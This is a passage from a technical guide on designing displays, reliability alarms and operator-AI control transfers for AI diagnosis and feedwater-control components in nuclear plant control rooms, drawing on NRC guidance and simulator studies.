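### One screen for the diagnosis aid

The following screen uses the illustrative outputs from the prediction set example: 62% for tube rupture, 27% for a small coolant leak and 7% for a steam line break, with a cut-off of 8%.

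| Part of the screen | Text |
|---|---|
| Heading | AI advice at 14:07:10, from readings since 14:06:10 |
| Possible events, likelier first | Steam generator tube rupture. Small coolant leak inside containment |
| Check next | Steam-line radiation. It rises after a tube rupture but not after a leak inside containment |
| Fits both events | Reactor pressure is falling |
| For tube rupture | Water level is rising in one steam generator |
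| Against tube rupture | Steam-line radiation is flat so far, but may take a few minutes to rise |
| Narrowly excluded | Steam line break |
| Not considered | Any event other than the eight in training. Operator actions since the trip |

The live radiation reading appears next to this panel, directly from the instrument and in the plant's usual format. The panel shows the percentages only on request, because neither 62% nor 27% would change what the crew should check. It includes a line for the steam line break because a list with a cut-off leaves out events at 7% and 0.1% alike, and the crew may want to know about an event that fell one percentage point below the cut-off.

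The crew can read a screen that displays only "tube rupture, 62%" in a second, and 62% does convey substantial doubt. But they must work out for themselves what else might be happening. They may see that reactor pressure is falling and take this as confirmation, although the small leak would also lower it. If the small leak is the true event, they could spend the next ten minutes in the wrong procedure.

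With the longer screen, the crew knows to watch the steam-line radiation reading, which they can see for themselves. If neither that reading nor the containment building readings change after several minutes, the last line of the panel becomes important because the event may be one the aid cannot recognize. The crew should then return to the diagnostic steps.

The full text takes perhaps half a minute to read, which is too long at the busiest moment. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* suggests that a recommendation, its rationale, the confidence in it and the next action may be more useful under time pressure than an exhaustive explanation. The diagnosis aid should keep the possible events, the next check and the line on what it has not considered in large type, and show the rest below in smaller type.

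The design matters most when the list has only one entry, as it probably would for the unfamiliar leak that the aid labelled "tube rupture, 91%". The screen should still show which reading would contradict the diagnosis: "Check next: steam-line radiation. If it stays flat, doubt this diagnosis." The crew would then have a reason to question the aid, even though the aid had detected nothing unusual.

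## Setting alarms for questionable AI performance

When a crew is too busy to watch the diagnosis aid's panel, an *AI performance alarm* can alert them to a possibly unreliable AI component, rather than a problem with the plant. The alarm also interrupts their work, so designers should reserve it for results that justify an interruption.

### Alarm, status mark or log entry

NUREG-0700's section on degraded interfaces and instrumentation advises designers to grade each alert by the operator's need to act, and to use an alarm when immediate action is needed. Designers should also send the alert to the people who can deal with it, who may be in maintenance rather than the control room. The research behind the section is in the NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025).

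Before adding an alarm for an AI component, designers should write down what the operator would do on hearing it and how long that would take. If nobody can name an action, there should be no alarm. A mark beside the AI's output is enough if operators only need the information when they next use the AI, and a log entry is enough if only engineers need it.

| Monitor result | Signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
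| The feedwater controller holds its valve still while steam flow rises and the level falls | Alarm | The operator has to take over the valve |
| The readings stop resembling the aid's training data after the crew has begun to act on its diagnosis | Alarm | The crew has to confirm the event from the instruments |
| The same change, before anyone has used the diagnosis | Status mark in place of the answer | The crew needs to know only when they turn to the aid |
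| The aid's networks disagree in one check and agree in the next | Log entry | Nobody needs to act |
| A level sensor drifts by a tenth of a point a week | Log entry and maintenance request | A technician has weeks to test it |

An alarm must also come early enough for the operator to act. Suppose the feedwater controller fails with the water level at 50%, and the level then falls by 2 points a minute (figures are illustrative). It reaches the 20% trip limit after 15 minutes. If the monitor takes 3 minutes to confirm the failure and the operator takes 2 minutes to respond, 10 minutes remain. If the level falls by 10 points a minute instead, the reactor trips after 3 minutes, just as the alarm sounds. No alarm can prevent that trip, so the conventional controller would have to take over automatically, and the alarm would only tell the operators that it had done so.

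### How crews miss failures in digital systems

The most relevant experiment the NRC reviewed used a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway. Two crews each worked through five accident scenarios, such as a tube rupture. In four of the five, some instrument readings were missing or wrong. The crews noticed the problem in most of these scenarios, typically because someone pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew, who then compared it with others. Sometimes they operated a valve and saw that a reading did not change as it should. They missed failures when concentrating on another part of the accident or on the details of a procedure.

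The bad readings also led crews to use the wrong procedures. Operators said they trusted the interface less when it showed incorrect information than when information was missing. Two crews are too few for statistical analysis, but their experience suggests that an AI performance alarm should alert the whole crew and identify a reading they can check.

The same research describes plant failures that looked like normal operation. At one plant, the computer for the overhead alarm windows locked up, and the crew worked for more than an hour without those alarms. An operator discovered this only when a separate printer recorded an alarm and the matching window stayed dark. At the Perry plant in 2007, a status light indicated that a power supply in the digital feedwater system was healthy when the supply could no longer carry the required load. When a second power supply failed, the feedwater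 pumps stopped and the reactor tripped on low water level.

An event at St. Lucie Unit 2 in 2006 more closely resembles an AI error, because the displayed value was wrong but plausible and no hardware had failed. A software fault made the calculated feedwater flow slightly lower than the real flow. The control system used that flow to calculate reactor power, so the displayed power was too low, and an operator raised the real power above the licensed limit.

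The NRC's researchers also examined the digital feedwater system of an operating plant. They took 22 possible failures in the controller of one main feedwater valve and worked out what the operators would see after each. Seventeen left automatic control working but made the system less able to withstand a further failure, and eight of these produced no indication. The other five ended automatic control, so an operator had to take over. Each of these five showed up on some display, but none triggered the plant's alarm system. The researchers concluded that operators should get an alarm when the system leaves automatic control. The invented feedwater controller should have the same alarm.

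In another of the 22 failures, the displayed water level dropped to zero while the real level stayed normal. The valve controller did not use that signal, so it kept working correctly. An operator who believed the display might add feedwater until the reactor tripped on high level, though the researchers thought this unlikely because other readings would contradict the display. An alarm that compares the level on the AI's display with the level the AI is using would detect the difference.

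Since silence can also mean that the alarm system has stopped, operators need a way to test it. Control rooms have long had this problem with lamps, because a dark lamp may have burned out. Revision 3 of NUREG-0700, which the NRC issued in 2020, calls for a lamp test, a spare lamp or a spare filament in illuminated pushbuttons if the lamps last less than 100,000 hours on average. An AI monitor can be tested similarly, with an input that should always trigger a detection. If the monitor doesn't detect it, the panel should change from "monitored" to "not monitored". When the AI is controlling equipment, that change should also trigger an alarm, because the operator can switch to the conventional controller.

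### Errors without an equipment fault

The NRC defines a degraded condition as one in which a system "operates at less than its fully intended function". A confident wrong diagnosis from software that is running without faults fits that definition, and a reviewer could reasonably cite the definition when asking for an alarm. But four of the section's five examples of conditions to announce are equipment problems: lost redundancy, overload, out-of-range readings and power failure. The fifth, degraded automation, comes closest to an AI error, but it depends on the automation being able to detect its own degradation.

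None of the guidelines in the section mentions AI or explains how to recognise a wrong answer when all the equipment is working. They support requiring an alarm but give little help in deciding what should trigger it.

The guidelines on data quality are more useful. They call for labels that show whether a value is valid, invalid or *unvalidated*, meaning no check was possible. In the first minutes of a suspected tube rupture, the panel can label the aid's diagnosis unvalidated because the steam-line radiation reading cannot yet confirm it. The panel can change the label once the radiation rises or has stayed flat for too long. An unvalidated diagnosis would not normally need an alarm, but an invalid one might.

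The NRC also advises designers to trace how each instrumentation failure would appear on the operators' displays, as the feedwater analysis did. For an AI component, that analysis also needs to cover wrong answers given while all the equipment is working. For the diagnosis aid, it should list each of the eight events the aid might name wrongly, with the reading that would reveal the error. If no reading would reveal it in time, an alarm can't either, and the designers should reconsider whether the aid should name that event.

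### How many of the alarms would be real

Even a monitor that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms if the AI is rarely unreliable. Suppose a monitor checks the feedwater controller once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the checks in which the AI is reliable. That makes about 1.4 false alarms a day. Suppose the AI is unreliable in one check in 10,000 and the monitor catches 90% of these. Over 1,000 days, the monitor would raise about 1,440 false alarms and 130 true ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false.

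| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI unreliable | 144 | 130 |
| AI sound | About 1,440,000 | About 1,440 |

Only 130 of the 1,570 alarms, about 8%, are real. Catching every unreliable check would raise that share only to 9%. To make half the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.009%.

A low share of real alarms does not by itself make an alarm useless. Answering it is worthwhile on average when

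r × b > (1 − r) × c

where r is the share of alarms that are real, b is the benefit of answering a real one and c is the cost of answering a false one. At 8%, the benefit has to be more than about 11 times the cost. Two minutes spent checking the feedwater valve would pay if a real alarm prevented a reactor trip, which can stop production for a day or more. The same two minutes would not pay if the conventional controller was going to take over anyway.

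The formula leaves out how false alarms affect the response to later alarms. Operators who have answered ten false alarms tend to answer the eleventh alarm late or ignore it, which researchers call the *cry wolf effect*. The benefit b therefore shrinks as false alarms accumulate.

A much larger share of alarms would be real for the diagnosis aid, provided that its alarm works only while the aid is displaying an answer. As an illustration, the aid might be unreliable in one check in ten during a disturbance, and the monitor's false alarm rate might rise to 5% because readings are changing quickly. In 1,000 such checks, the monitor would produce 90 real detections and 45 false ones, so two-thirds would be real. At steady power, when nobody is using the aid, the monitor can log a detection without raising an alarm.

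### Waiting for three detections

A common way to reduce false alarms is to sound the alarm only after several detections in a row. If each check had a 0.001 probability of a false detection and successive checks were independent, the probability of three false detections in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. With one check a minute, that would mean a false alarm about every 1,900 years.

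The rule also delays real alarms by at least two minutes, and it misses any problem that lasts for fewer than three checks. The chance that the first three checks of a real problem all detect it is 0.9³, or 73%. But if the problem lasts ten minutes, the chance of three detections in a row at some point is above 99%. On these figures, the rule's benefits seem to clearly outweigh its drawbacks for any failure that leaves the operator a few minutes to spare.

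The 1,900-year estimate is wrong because successive checks are not independent. A noisy sensor or a power change that causes one false detection will probably still be present a minute later. Suppose that after each false detection there is a 50% chance that the next check is also false. The 1.44 false detections a day then occur in about 0.72 runs a day, and a quarter of those runs reach three checks, so the three-detection rule gives a false alarm every five or six days.

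Missed detections also cluster within particular problems. A monitor that catches 90% of unreliable checks may flag every unreliable check during nine problems and none during the tenth, much as the nearest-neighbour monitor missed most slow dilutions. Waiting longer would not help it detect the tenth problem.

This also changes the share of alarms that are real, because a crew hears a run of detections as one alarm. If each problem lasts ten minutes and one check in 10,000 is unreliable, a problem occurs about every 69 days. If nine in ten problems are detected, the crew hears a real alarm about every 77 days. In that time it would also hear about 55 false alarms if a single detection were enough to trigger one, and about 14 under the three-detection rule. The rule therefore raises the real share from just under 2% to about 7%, which is a useful gain, but nearly all the alarms are still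 false.

Engineers should therefore measure the runs instead of multiplying probabilities. They can feed several months of recorded plant data, including power changes and sensor tests, through the monitor and count the alarms each rule would have produced. Requiring two different monitors to agree may work better than repeating one. Noise in one calculation would rarely make both the water balance and the comparison with the conventional controller wrong, though a failed level sensor could.

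The alarm also needs separate limits for starting and clearing. If it starts when the two controllers' valve positions differ by 10 points and clears when the difference drops below 10, a difference that hovers around 10 will set it off repeatedly. Clearing at 6 points would prevent this. These values are also illustrative.

### Grading the alarm by likelihood

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes more failures to be missed. Operators who have experienced a missed failure can no longer assume that the AI is working properly when no alarm sounds. They have to keep checking it themselves, which takes up the attention that the monitor was meant to save.

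A *likelihood alarm* has more than two states, so it can distinguish a possible problem from a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. People did a tracking task while judging whether a display of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood displays could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

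Colcombe's dissertation reports less encouraging results from four experiments with alerts on a cockpit display of nearby aircraft. The alerts had two or three stages, and people responded to them while doing a tracking task or a memory task. When the alerting system gave more false alarms, people made larger tracking errors and their memory was less accurate. Three-stage alerts did not eliminate this effect. Audible alerts also tended to draw attention quickly to the traffic and away from the other task.

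The difference may arise because a graded alarm can either sort existing alerts or add new ones. In the earlier example, the diagnosis aid's warning appeared on 14 of 20 wrong answers and 18 of 180 right ones, so 14 of the 32 warnings (44%) were justified. Suppose the engineers split these warnings into two grades.

| Grade | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
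| Probably unreliable | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Possibly unreliable | 4 | 16 | 20% |

The crew can act immediately on an upper-grade warning and look for a confirming reading after a lower-grade one, and the total number of warnings stays at 32. But if the engineers lower the threshold to create an early caution stage, the crew gets more interruptions, most of them false. Colcombe's participants had that problem when the threshold fell, regardless of the number of stages.

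Only the upper grade should therefore make a sound. The lower grade can be a mark on the panel. Some crews will learn to ignore the mark and would then miss four wrong answers in this example, but a sound would interrupt them unnecessarily 16 times. Both experiments used laboratory or cockpit tasks, so a designer would still need to find out whether nuclear crews use the lower grade at all.

### When the plant and the AI go wrong together

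If the plant has a type of leak that the diagnosis aid was not trained on, the aid may become unreliable just as the reactor trips. Dozens of plant alarms can sound in the first minute, and the AI performance alarm sounds among them because the same event caused them all. The AI performance alarm is therefore most likely to sound when the crew has the least attention to give it.

The crew may also misread an alarm message such as "Readings unlike training data" and suspect a faulty instrument when the readings are correct and the plant is in an unusual state. The NRC asks designers to consider whether operators could mistake a real process failure for an instrument failure. An AI performance alarm can encourage that mistake, so its message should never imply that the plant is normal.

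The simplest way to handle competing alarms is a fixed priority rule that ranks alarms requiring action on the reactor or its cooling above alarms about the diagnosis aid. This is sound for an aid that only advises, because the crew can work without it. The rule fails if the crew is already following a wrong diagnosis, since the alarm that would warn them may be near the bottom of a long list. The feedwater controller needs a different rule, because its failure while it is moving a valve is also a plant problem. During that time, its alarm should have the same priority as the alarm for a falling water level.

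Grouping alarms reduces the number of messages. One unfamiliar event might trigger the distance check, the ensemble check and the radiation rule within a minute, but all three require the same action from the crew. A single alarm, "diagnosis aid unreliable", can replace all three, with the causes available on request. However, the crew can miss a later, different fault if they have already acknowledged the alarm. A new cause should therefore reactivate the alarm if it requires a different action.

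Suppression keeps an alarm off the main display but leaves it on a list that operators can open. Designers use it for alarms that are expected in a given plant state, such as low flow from a pump that the operators have stopped. Suppressing AI performance alarms for the first ten minutes after a trip would make the control room quieter, but it would leave a doubtful diagnosis on the screen with no warning, just when the crew wants one. Suppressing these alarms is defensible only if the software also withdraws the diagnosis.

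Automatic withdrawal avoids most of the competition for attention because the panel switches to its "No diagnosis" message and the crew has nothing to acknowledge. But the software will also remove some correct answers. In the example, it would remove 32 answers, of which 18 (56%) were right. Withdrawal helps only if the crew, working alone, would correctly diagnose more than 18 of those 32 disturbances.

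The hypothetical crew diagnosed 80% of all disturbances correctly. At that rate, it would get about 26 of the 32 right instead of 18. The true figure is probably lower, because readings that confuse the aid are likely to be hard for people too. The comparison also assumes that a crew would follow a flagged answer. A crew that checked the flagged answer carefully might do better than one given no answer. Designers should use simulator trials with crews, rather than intuition, to find out which works better.

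It is reasonable to withdraw the AI's diagnosis silently if nobody has acted on it. If the crew has already opened a procedure because of it, removing the text could leave them following the wrong procedure without warning. They now have a specific and fairly urgent task, which is to confirm the event before the next irreversible step, and that meets the test for an alarm. A computerised procedure system could report which procedure is open. With paper procedures, an operator could press a button to record that the crew is using the diagnosis.

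### An alarm for the diagnosis aid

The following entry covers the unfamiliar leak that the aid confidently diagnoses as a tube rupture. The distance check and the ensemble both missed it, so the alarm relies on the steam-line radiation reading. All values are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The aid has listed only tube rupture for 5 minutes, the crew has opened the tube rupture procedure, and steam-line radiation has not risen |
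| Message | "14:12 DIAGNOSIS AID UNRELIABLE. Tube rupture not confirmed: steam-line radiation flat for 5 min. Cause of disturbance unknown" |
| Priority | Below alarms that require action on the reactor or its cooling, above maintenance alarms. One short tone, unlike any plant alarm |
| Automatic action | The panel withdraws the diagnosis, but keeps a line showing what it was and when it appeared |
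| Response | Before isolating a steam generator, compare the steam-line reading with another radiation detector on the steam side. If both are flat, return to the diagnostic steps. Leave fault-finding on the aid until later |
| Reset | Acknowledging the alarm stops the tone. The advice returns only when the senior operator restores it, after the contradiction has cleared for 10 minutes |
| Record | The rule that triggered the alarm, the sensor readings and AI outputs from 10 minutes before it, the software version, the crew's response and, after the event, whether the alarm was right |

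The senior operator has to restore the advice because an answer that disappears and returns every minute would distract the crew more than a steady wrong one. Engineers need the last item in the record, the later judgement on each alarm, to calculate how many alarms were real. Without it, they would have to keep relying on their simulator estimates to set the threshold.

The alarm waits five minutes because a shorter wait would often set it off during a real tube rupture, before the radiation reading had time to rise, while a longer one might let the crew isolate a healthy steam generator before the alarm sounded. A fast crew could do so even within five minutes, so the tube rupture procedure should itself require a radiation check before isolating a steam generator, whether or not the alarm has sounded.

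## Passing control between operator and AI in normal operation

Most transfers of control happen when nothing has gone wrong. An operator gives the AI control of the feedwater valve before a power increase, takes it back for a valve test, or stops a computerised procedure before a step that needs judgement. The crew has time to prepare, so these transfers should be easier than a takeover after a failure. But the equipment can still move suddenly during the transfer, and an operator can misunderstand what the AI is controlling afterwards.

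### Who or what may start a transfer

*Adaptive automation* changes the division of work between people and automation while the plant is running. In *Adaptive Automation*, a research letter for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) list possible triggers for such a change: an operator's command, the operator's condition (such as fatigue), the operator's performance, the state of the system, a particular event, or some combination of these.

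If only operators can start a transfer, they always know that one is happening. But starting one takes effort, possibly when they are already busy, and O'Hara and Higgins cite research in which operators skipped such actions to keep their workload down. An automatic trigger requires no effort from them, but the transfer can distract or disorient them and briefly worsen their performance.

| What starts the transfer | Main risk | How to confirm authority |
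|---|---|---|
| Operator | A busy operator leaves the AI off when it would help | Only the operator assigned to feedwater can make the request |
| AI | The AI misjudges the situation, or interrupts other work | The AI can only request a transfer, and nothing changes until the operator accepts |
| Schedule | The time arrives when the plant is not in the planned state | The schedule prompts a request, which still needs the usual checks and the operator's acceptance |
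| Plant condition | Control switches back and forth near a limit | The operator gets notice and can block the change |

Switching back and forth is a particular problem for triggers based on the operator's condition, because they rely on physiological measurements that can cross a threshold repeatedly within a short time. O'Hara and Higgins also consider it unsettled which measurements to use. It would be hard to justify transferring control of a feedwater valve on the basis of such measurements.

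Letting automation act is easier to justify when an operator has failed to, and the reactor trip already works this way. O'Hara and Higgins cite a suggestion that operators can accept automation that does what they could not or did not do, but may resist automation that blocks something they want to do. For the feedwater controller, even intervening after operator inaction is doubtful. If the operator leaves the valve alone while the indicated level falls, the operator may have missed a problem or may have correctly recognised shrink. A warning is enough here because the AI could be wrong and the protection system still guards against a dangerously low level.

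### What NUREG-0700 covers

Revision 3 of NUREG-0700 has five guidelines on adaptive automation. Applied to the feedwater controller, they mean that designers should define in advance who does what in each arrangement, and the panel should have a control for changing the arrangement. If something other than the operator's request can cause a change, the operator should get notice in time to override it, and the panel should identify the cause. The panel should also confirm that the change has happened.

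Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes examined in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* whether NRC reviewers could use this guidance to assess an adaptive system. In their letter, which the NRC published in January 2022, they judged the guidelines sufficient for monitoring such a system and detecting its failure. They found no adequate guidance on which triggers suit which application, where to set the thresholds, how many arrangements to offer, or how long an arrangement should last before it can change.

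They also found that the guidance on overrides is incomplete. Operators should have time to override an automatic change, but NUREG-0700 does not cover the controls for doing so. A design could satisfy the guideline on notice by displaying "AI will take the valve in 30 seconds", even if the button to refuse were three screens away.

NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide to reviewing the design process, has a related gap. It assumes that each function stays with either the operator or the automation, so it does not help a reviewer judge whether operators can manage a changing role. Higgins and colleagues list the topics that need new guidance but do not draft it. In the meantime, they suggest that reviewers adapt existing criteria, extrapolate from general human factors principles and rely on the applicant's own tests. Revision 4 of NUREG-0700, by O'Hara and colleagues, did not update the automation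 section, so most of these gaps probably remain.

According to an appendix to NUREG-0700, adaptive automation helps with gathering information and carrying out actions, but it may disrupt performance when it takes over analysis or decisions. For the two invented AI components, this favours adaptive use of the feedwater controller over a diagnosis aid that switches itself on when the crew seems busy.

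The evidence behind such advice may not carry over to control rooms. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) caution that many of the studies they reviewed used students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop displays. Their paper, *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, describes the groundwork for the NRC's automation guidelines.

### Six steps in each direction

The following sequence applies these guidelines to the feedwater valve. All values are illustrative.

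| Step | Operator gives the valve to the AI | Operator takes the valve back |
|---|---|---|
| Check preconditions | Power is between 30% and 100% and changing by no more than 5% a minute. Level sensors agree within 2 points. The monitors are working | None. The operator can take the valve at any time |
| Show goal and pending actions | "AI will hold level at 50%. First action: open valve from 40% to 44%" | "AI was closing valve from 44% to 41%" |
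| Match settings | The AI's command starts from the present valve position | Manual control starts from the present valve position |
| Confirm acceptance | The operator presses "Give to AI", and the AI's software reports that it is ready. Until then the operator keeps the valve | One press is enough |
| Display the new mode | "VALVE: AI", once the valve is following the AI's commands | "VALVE: OPERATOR", once it is following manual commands |
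| Log the change | Time, operator, reason, both valve positions and software version | The same |

The two columns differ because blocking a transfer of control has different consequences in each direction. If a faulty sensor stops the operator from giving the AI control of the valve, the operator keeps control, which already works. If the same fault stopped the operator from taking control back, the AI would keep operating the valve while its inputs were suspect. O'Hara and colleagues state the general principle that personnel should be able to redirect automation, stop it and take control if necessary.

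When the AI requests a handback, for example because a planned power reduction will soon take the plant below 30%, it should keep control until the operator accepts. Otherwise the valve could be left uncontrolled for a time. The request should come several minutes before the limit, and if nobody answers, the conventional controller should take over.

The mode display should show which signal is driving the valve, not which button the operator pressed. If the AI fails to start, a display based on the button would show "VALVE: AI" while nothing was controlling the level. NUREG-0700 separately calls for an alert when automation fails to start.

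At a change of shift, the AI can keep controlling the valve while a new operator takes over supervising it. The incoming operator should accept each function by name after seeing its goal, its pending actions and any temporary limit the previous shift set. It would also be sensible not to transfer functions to or from the AI during the handover briefing, because a transfer would make the briefing out of date.

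### Keeping the valve still

Control engineers call a transfer without a jump *bumpless transfer*. A conventional controller needs special treatment because it remembers past errors. In its simplest form, it calculates the valve position, u, as:

u = K × e + I

Here e is the target level minus the measured level, K sets how strongly the controller responds, and I is a running sum that grows by (K/T) × e every second. The running sum removes errors that persist, and T sets how fast it does so. (A real feedwater controller would also use the steam and feedwater flows.)

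Suppose K is 2 and T is 200 seconds. The operator is controlling the valve by hand at 40% open and keeping the level at 48%, while the controller runs in the background with a target of 50%. The controller calculates a 2-point error that it cannot correct, so I grows by 0.02 points a second, or 12 points in ten minutes. If the controller's output matched the valve position at the start, switching to the controller then would immediately open the valve from 40% to 52%.

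The jump would also be confusing. Because of shrink, the indicated level falls just after the controller opens the valve to raise it. An operator might conclude that the controller has failed and take back control of the valve.

To prevent this, the software resets the running sum continually while the controller is on standby:

I = v − K × e

where v is the actual valve position. In the example, I is 40 − 4, or 36, so the controller's output is 36 + 4, or 40%, the same as the valve. After the switch, the valve opens from there at about 1.2 points a minute.

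A neural network may have no running sum to reset. If it calculates 44% when the valve is at 40%, the software can add the difference to its output and let the correction fade:

u(t) = a(t) + (v₀ − a₀) × exp(−t/τ)

Here a(t) is the network's output at time t, v₀ and a₀ are the valve position and the network's output at the moment of transfer, and τ sets how fast the correction fades. With τ at 60 seconds and a steady network output, the valve moves from 40% to 42.5% after one minute and 43.8% after three. Any change in the network's output still reaches the valve immediately, so the AI can respond if steam flow changes while the correction is fading. If the network uses its own earlier commands as inputs, the software should replace them with actual valve positions while the AI is on standby.

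Smoothing the transfer can also hide a serious disagreement. If the AI calculates a position of 60% when a steady level needs 40%, a gradual transfer only delays the mistake. The panel should show both positions and block the transfer if they differ by more than, say, 5 percentage points.

When the AI returns control to the operator, an on-screen control can copy the valve's current position. A rotary knob needs a motor to do this. Without one, it might still point to 30% when the valve is at 60%. Raise and lower buttons avoid the problem because they have no position of their own.

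### AI that carries out procedures

In a computerised procedure, control can pass between the operator and the software at every step. O'Hara and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the software carries out a predefined series of steps and then stops for the operator. The operator can also choose to control each transition between steps.

The meaning of "pause" depends on the component. Procedure software can stop before its next action, unless that would separate two actions that belong together, such as opening one valve and closing another. The feedwater controller can't stop, because the level will soon drift if the valve stays still while steam flow changes. For the controller, a pause should mean that the power increase stops and the AI continues to hold the level.

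O'Hara and Higgins describe two earlier systems that let operators choose how much to automate. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a power generation control system with three settings. In manual, the operators decide and act without its help; in semi-automated, it monitors the plant and gives guidance; and in automatic, it performs the control actions. The system cannot change a safety-related system, so it prompts the operator to do so. After a reactor or turbine trip, it returns to manual, which gives the crew more work at a busy moment. The French utility EDF built a prototype called FITNESS, which ran on a plant simulator and let operators choose whether to perform procedure steps manually or automatically. Neither system is evidence that a learned controller can manage a start-up.

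More recent research from Tsinghua University in China concerns software that uses the operators' own screens. In *AutoGraph*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) recorded where people clicked in a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor and built a map of the screens and the items on them. When the software receives a procedure step, it finds the item on the map and clicks through the screens to reach it.

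The software was faster than six graduate students in every comparison across five tasks, but all 29 steps in those tasks consisted of finding a reading and checking whether it had a given value. The software did not operate any equipment, and the study did not test licensed operators or transfers of control. The speed advantage is also unsurprising, because the researchers had already mapped where the software should click. A designer would still need to know what the software does if the plant changes partway through a step, or if a button has moved since the map was made.

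The six students made two errors on a step that required them to check a pressure of 7,018,684 pascals. Xiao and colleagues then used a standard method for estimating human error, which gave a probability of 0.82%, but the observed rate was one in three if each student attempted the step once. The comparison is unfair to the method because the researchers chose the step for its errors and the students were competing for a prize for the fastest time. Even so, it gives little reason to rely on the estimate.

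*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions about the operator to decide how much the AI may do. A simulated operator predicts workload and the time needed for a task, and a language model helps estimate the probability of human error. A "safety gate" then combines these estimates. If the predicted risk is low, the software may help the operator move between screens. If it is high, the software can only suggest actions, which the operator has to approve.

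Requiring approval keeps the decision with a person, but this gate requires approval when it predicts that the person is overloaded. The error estimate can also take up to 150 seconds, by which time the situation may have changed. If the permitted actions depend on a prediction, the operator can't know in advance which ones the software will take alone. A fixed list of actions that always require approval, such as starting a pump, would be easier to learn.

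Xiao and colleagues tested NuHF-Claw in a simulator using a set of reactor shutdown test procedures. Their paper lists three graduate students as participants in one place and six participants in another. They report that the predicted times and workloads agreed with the participants' recorded actions and questionnaire answers. They did not compare people working with and without the system, so the study does not show that the gate prevented any errors.

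In the Halden discussion paper *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024) argue that adaptive computerised procedures could significantly affect safety through their effect on operators. The Tsinghua studies did not measure that effect.

### A power increase with four hold points

Suppose the plant is at 25% power and the crew plans to raise it to 80%, at 0.5% a minute between hold points. The AI will control the feedwater valve once power reaches 35%. The operator controls the speed of the feedwater pumps throughout and raises it as the plant needs more water. These figures are illustrative.

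| Power | Crew's task at the hold | Feedwater panel |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Give the valve to the AI and watch it for ten minutes | "VALVE: AI since 09:10. PUMP SPEED: OPERATOR. Holding level at 50%. Power increase waits for your release" |
| 50% | Start the second feedwater pump | "VALVE: AI. PUMP SPEED: OPERATOR. Valve will close slightly as second pump starts. Level may dip briefly" |
| 65% | Change shift | "VALVE: AI. PUMP SPEED: OPERATOR. Valve 55%, planned 55%. New operator has not yet accepted" |
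| 80% | Confirm steady operation | "VALVE: AI. PUMP SPEED: OPERATOR. Valve 60%, planned 60%. No pending actions" |

Power stays constant at each hold until the operator releases it, so an unanswered prompt causes a delay but does not leave the plant changing without supervision. The ten minutes at 35% let the operator see the AI control a steady level before it has to follow a changing steam flow. At 50%, the panel describes the AI's next action because an operator who has just started a pump could mistake the closing valve for a fault.

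The planned valve position comes from earlier power increases or a plant model. The operator can compare the AI's behaviour with this position as well as with the water level, which the AI is meant to keep constant.

### The AI has the valve but not the pumps

Suppose the panel displays only "FEEDWATER: AI". At the 65% hold, the incoming operator reads this and assumes that the AI also controls the pump speed, so nobody raises the speed during the next stage.

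The flow through the valve is roughly proportional to the valve's opening times the square root of the pressure difference across it. As power rises, the plant needs more feedwater, but the pressure difference falls below its planned value unless pump speed also increases. The AI compensates by opening the valve further.

| Power | Pressure difference, as a share of the plan | Planned valve position | Actual valve position | Water level |
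|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| 72% | 64% | 58% | 73% | 50% |
| 80% | 36% | 60% | 100% | 50% |

At 72% power, for example, the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so the valve has to open to 58 / 0.8, or about 73%. The level stays on target up to 80% power, when the valve is fully open and the AI cannot add more water. If steam flow then rises slightly, the level starts to fall. The operator may blame the AI and take control of the valve, but it will not open any further. The remedy is to raise the pump speed, which was already the operator's job.

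O'Hara and colleagues give a similar example of automation that keeps the water level steady in a leaking tank. As long as the automation can pump in enough water, the operators may not know about the leak. When the level finally drops, they have to work out quickly whether the automation or the tank has failed. O'Hara and colleagues recommend displaying the automation together with the plant equipment it affects.

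In this case, the operator is wrong about which functions the AI controls. An operator can also be wrong about the AI's *mode*, which is the one of several ways it is currently performing a function. If the feedwater controller had one mode for steady power and another for power changes, the same rise in steam flow could move the valve differently in each. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that operators do not monitor mode changes well, are often unaware of them, and make more automation-related errors when a system has many modes.

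Showing each function on a separate line, as in the four-hold example, would correct the incoming operator's mistaken assumption. The panel could also mark a difference of more than 10 points between the actual and planned valve positions. That mark would appear by 72% power, at least 16 minutes before the valve was fully open. It should read "Raise pump speed", because "Valve position abnormal" would direct the operator's attention to the wrong function.

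Reducing the number of control arrangements would also help. If the valve and the pump speed could each be assigned to the AI, the conventional controller or the operator, there would be nine combinations to learn. The designers could permit only three: the operator controls both, the conventional controller controls both, or the AI controls the valve while the conventional controller controls the pump speed. The third arrangement would have prevented the error in this example, because the pump speed would have risen automatically.

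It would also raise the question of what happens to the pumps when the operator takes back the valve. If they go to manual at the same time, the operator suddenly has two jobs. Leaving them automatic makes the operator's task easier but creates a fourth arrangement that the designers did not intend to offer. For a planned transfer, leaving the pumps automatic is probably better, and the designers should add that arrangement to the permitted list and train crews in it. The panel would then show "VALVE: OPERATOR. PUMP SPEED: AUTOMATIC" from the moment the operator takes over the valve.

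## Taking control when the AI fails

In a takeover, unlike a planned transfer, something has already gone wrong and the water level may be changing. The operator has to control the valve while working out what the AI was doing and whether its last action was right.

### Four kinds of failure

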